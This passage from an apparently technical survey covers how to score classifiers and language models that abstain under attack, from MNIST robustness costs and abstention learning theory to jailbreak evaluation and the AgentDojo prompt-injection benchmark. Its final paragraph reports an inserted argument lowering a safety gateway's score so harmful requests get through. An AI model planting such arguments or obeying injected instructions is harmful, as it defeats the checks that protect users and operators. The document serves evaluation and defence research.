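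They use two kinds of cost. The step cost is 1 for perturbations up to a chosen size and 0 beyond it. The ramp cost falls gradually:

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^b.$$

With a radius of 0.4 and $b = 1$, abstaining on a digit perturbed by 0.02 incurs a loss of 0.95, while abstaining on one perturbed by 0.3 incurs a loss of 0.25. With $b = 4$, the losses are about 0.81 and 0.004, so abstaining on large perturbations adds almost no loss.

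Part of the motivation for this measure was CCAT, Stutz and colleagues' method of training a network to become less confident as a perturbation grows. On MNIST, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50% at a radius of 0.4. The other four earlier methods in the comparison scored 0% at that radius. But for 99.30% of the test digits, CCAT rejected some perturbed version within 0.02 of the original, about 5 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

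The table compares the total robust loss of CCAT and a margin rule on the same digits, also at a radius of 0.4.

| Cost of an abstention | CCAT | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on unchanged digits only | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| 1 up to a change of 0.004 | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 up to a change of 0.02 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| 1 up to a change of 0.08 | 100% | 9.9% |
| Ramp with $b = 4$ | 91.4% | 11.6% |
| Ramp with $b = 1$ | 97.7% | 34.0% |

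CCAT abstains because of how it was trained. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) treats its reliable rejection of perturbed inputs as a strength, which it is if the only goal is to avoid wrong answers. But a classifier doesn't have to abstain on digits that have changed so little. Before Lorenz and colleagues tampered with the training data, their network was 98.8% accurate, and on 97.3% of digits its answer provably stayed the same under perturbations of up to 0.02. On nearly all of these digits, when CCAT abstains, the operator loses a correct answer that another classifier could have given.

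Chen and colleagues also prove that a classifier can abstain under attack and still answer correctly when the perturbation is small. Suppose a two-class classifier is always right on clean inputs, and each input is at least $\frac{3}{4}\epsilon$ from the decision boundary. A margin rule makes the classifier abstain within $\frac{1}{4}\epsilon$ of the boundary. A perturbation smaller than $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon$ leaves the input outside that zone, so the answer is still correct. A larger one, up to the permitted size $\epsilon$, can cause an abstention but never a wrong answer, because it takes the input at most $\frac{1}{4}\epsilon$ past the boundary, where the rule still abstains.

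The choice of cost can still reverse a ranking. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Chen and colleagues combined one of their training methods with either a confidence threshold or the margin rule. If only abstentions on clean digits count, the margin rule has the lower loss, at 4.2% against 6.0%. With a ramp cost and $b = 1$, the confidence threshold has a much lower loss, at 9.5% against 29.2%, because the margin rule abstains on many digits with large perturbations.

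The curve of robust error that they recommend publishing lets each reader apply their own cost. A reader with a step cost can take the loss from one point on the curve, and a reader with a ramp cost and $b = 1$ can take it as the average over the curve.

The size of the perturbation is only a rough guide to the harm. It is a good measure of whether the classifier should have been able to answer, but an examiner spends the same time on a claim whether the attacker changed it a little or a lot. Text also has no natural distance to put into the formula. The total robust loss combines wrong answers with abstentions, so a reader could take CCAT's 99.4% to mean that the classifier almost always gives wrong answers. The total robust loss therefore works better alongside adversarial error than as a replacement for it.

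### When abstaining on an attack is free

Some theoretical work goes the other way and charges nothing for abstaining on an attacker's input. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a learner that receives $n$ inputs one at a time. For each, it answers yes or no or abstains, and then sees the correct answer. Nature draws some of the inputs from a fixed distribution, and the attacker can insert any others. The attacker can't falsify the correct answers, but the learner never finds out which inputs came from the attacker. The error to minimise is

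$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i \notin \{y_i, a\}\} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = a \text{ and input } i \text{ is natural}\}.$$

Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions do so only on natural inputs. Reporting natural error together with adversarial error that counts any wrong class follows the same principle. As motivation, Goel and colleagues mention a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms and a car that hands control to its driver in unfamiliar weather.

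Abstaining without penalty can help a learner resist an attacker. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes above some unknown cut-off. If the learner must always answer, the attacker can force an unlimited number of mistakes by repeatedly choosing numbers from the range where the cut-off might still lie. A learner that may abstain can do so in that range when few natural inputs fall there.

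Goel and colleagues proved that if the learner knows the natural distribution, the error grows no faster than $d^2\log n$, however many inputs the attacker inserts. The VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs to which the possible rules can assign every combination of answers. For cut-offs it is 1. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, their bound for problems with $d = 1$ is much larger, on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$.

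Edelman and Goel (2026) showed in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that most of this difference is unavoidable. They constructed a problem with $d = 1$ in which every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected error at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs in 100 blocks of 100. One block, chosen at random, is natural, and the attacker supplies the other 99 so that the learner can't tell which is natural. An abstention then has a 1 in 100 chance of falling in the natural block and counting as an error. Within each block, about 1 input in 100 has the answer yes, and until the learner has seen it, answering no carries a similar risk. Whatever the learner does, its expected error is roughly 1/100 per input, or about 100 in total.

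Edelman and Goel also found a learner for problems in which a straight line in a plane separates the two answers. Its error over $n$ inputs grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$, even without knowledge of the distribution. Earlier work had shown that if abstention isn't allowed, an attacker can defeat learners on this problem by adding correctly labelled examples. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in that work could use many examples to cause one mistake on a particular input, whereas one mistake among $n$ inputs hardly matters in the newer setting. For a million inputs, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the three rates $\log n$, $\sqrt{n}$ and $n^{2/3}$ are about 14, 1,000 and 10,000.

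All of these bounds limit the number of wrong answers and of abstentions on natural inputs, but not the number of cases a person may have to review. If the attacker inserts 100,000 inputs and the learner abstains on every one, the error is still zero, but a person may have to review them all. Goel and colleagues mention a version with different penalties as a possible extension. Any fixed penalty for abstaining on the attacker's inputs could make the total grow with their number, which the theory avoids by not penalizing those abstentions. The theory therefore suits systems in which an abstention causes almost no work or harm, such as one that drops a suspicious message from an unknown sender.

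### Refusals by language models

A language model abstains by refusing a request. Refusing is the correct response to a harmful request, so outcomes C and A coincide in that case. If the request is harmless but an attacker has planted instructions in a document the model reads, refusing leaves the user without help, although the attacker also gets nothing.

For harmful requests, the inflation usually comes from responses that are neither refusals nor successes. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, note that many evaluations search for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" and count everything else as a success for the attacker, including irrelevant or confused responses. For models that read images and text, they instead classify each response as a refusal, a failure to follow the instruction, or a successful attack. On one set of requests, a model refused 12%, failed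 to follow 84% and complied with 4%. Searching for refusal phrases would have given a success rate of 88%.

In a second stage, Ren and colleagues rate successful attacks on a five-point scale for how fully the response serves the harmful purpose. They also divide refusals into hard (explicit), soft (vague), and informative (containing some guidance). An informative refusal may give the attacker part of what they wanted, so an evaluator shouldn't assume every refusal is harmless. Another language model assigns the categories, with people checking the difficult cases, and the model's mistakes will affect the rates.

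AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, tests AI agents against planted instructions. The agent works on a user's task with tools such as email, and some of the data it reads contains a request from the attacker. The targeted success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker asked. Utility under attack is the share in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. An agent that stops work whenever it finds a suspicious instruction scores zero on both. The targeted success rate alone would make that agent look perfect, while measuring only the loss of utility would count every refusal as a success for the attacker.

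Hu and colleagues, who cite AgentDojo for their own targeted success rate, also tested a gateway that uses Jev to block harmful requests before they reach a language model. The gateway blocks a request if Jev's score reaches 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and no person reviews the decision. They counted an attack as successful only if the server behind the gateway received the request. In all three trials, an inserted argument lowered a request's score from 2.5 to below 1.9, and the request went through. Measuring attacks meant to get other people's harmless requests blocked would take a separate test.
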